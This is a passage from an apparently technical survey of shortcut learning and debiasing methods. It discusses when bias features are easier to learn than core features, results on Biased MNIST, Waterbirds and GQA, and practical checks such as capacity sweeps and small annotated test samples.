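Benchmarks designed around one bias can miss this problem. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, points out that such tests show whether a model avoids a known shortcut but not whether it uses meaningful features. Clark and colleagues note that a challenge test may also contain a bias its designers overlooked, and would then unfairly penalise a model for ignoring it. How several shortcuts interact within one model is also not well understood. *MiMu* (2025) suggests that adding a weak shortcut can reduce reliance on a strong one, but leaves the effect for further study.

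### Why the assumption is still useful

The two-futures argument rules out a guarantee, but people usually know something about the task they choose. Somebody who collects pictures of digits knows that shape defines the label. The bias feature is the easier one in most of the benchmarks, and the X-ray example of Murali and colleagues shows that this also happens in medical data. The assumption that the bias feature is easier can therefore be worth using if people check it.

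Bias labels are also expensive and can be incomplete. Dividing GQA, a dataset of questions about images, by answer type and the main concept in the question gives 133,328 groups. On the seven-bias version of Biased MNIST, Shrestha and colleagues found that Learning from Failure scored 56.6% and ordinary training 42.0%, while five methods that used labels for one bias at a time scored between 27.2% and 40.6%. Those that reduced reliance on the labelled bias generally still relied on the others. Labelling more biases did not solve the problem, since seven features with ten values each give ten million combinations for every digit.

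This supports detecting biases by how easily they are learned, but not using a smaller network to do it, because both networks in Learning from Failure are the same size. The method also did worse than ordinary training on CelebA and gained only 0.3 points on GQA.

Partial separation can also be enough. In Alavi's linear model, every group is classified correctly once the core feature outweighs the remaining bias features combined. If the core feature in the UrbanCars example were right 92% of the time instead of 80%, its contribution would be 2.4, which is more than the nearby object's 2.2, so removing the background would be sufficient.

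This guarantee holds only if the correction leaves the core feature intact. Alavi removed only the background from the Waterbirds images and let 5% of the edits replace the bird with one of the other class without changing the label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. The bird was still more reliable than the watermark, but only 21% of the images belonged to the rarer class. In the linear model, a misleading watermark and a preference for the more common class can together outweigh the bird at this error rate. A small model that learns part of the core feature could do similar harm, because it also makes that feature less useful to the main model while other biases remain.

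### Checks before relying on a separation

In a **capacity sweep**, the user trains the small model at several sizes, or the two branches at several depths, and changes nothing else. A good setting lies in a range where the results change little. The user can spot some warning signs without bias labels. For example, in the sweep by Sanh and colleagues, the main model's accuracy on ordinary MNLI data fell below chance when the small model had learned too much. With a few labelled examples, the user can also measure accuracy separately on aligned and conflicting cases to detect a model that has merely learned to answer against the bias.

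Averaging results over several seeds can hide runs in which the networks swapped roles, as *DeNetDM*'s branches of equal depth seem to have done. Recording which feature each network learned in every run, along with the final accuracy, would reveal these swaps.

If the suspected bias feature is labeled, the user can swap the roles of the two features by training an ordinary network to predict each in turn, with and without the correlation between them, and testing it on balanced data.

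| The correlation lowers accuracy when the network predicts | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Only the core feature | The bias feature is easier, as the methods assume |
| Only the suspected bias feature | The core feature is easier, and a correction may remove it |
| Both | The features are about equally hard, so a clean separation is unlikely |
| Neither | The network learns either feature despite the correlation, and may need no correction |

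The test should use both the small model's architecture and the main model's, because the features that are easy to learn may differ between them.

People who understand the task have to annotate a small sample to show which features should count, since the training data cannot settle this. The sample needs enough examples that conflict with the bias. If accuracy is near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 such examples and about 5 with 400. If only 1% of the data conflict with the bias, a random sample would need about 10,000 examples to include 100 of them. Conflicting cases can be found faster among the examples that the small model gets confidently wrong, but accuracy on those alone would not represent the rest. The final test should not include examples used to choose the model's size or depth.

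The sample can reveal further biases if the user changes one property at a time, such as the background or a watermark, and records how much the logits change. Counting changed answers is less sensitive. When Alavi trained networks on images with eight redundant shortcuts, changing one shortcut rarely altered the answer because the other seven still supported it. A test based on changed answers found no shortcut in three of five runs, while one based on logits found all eight.
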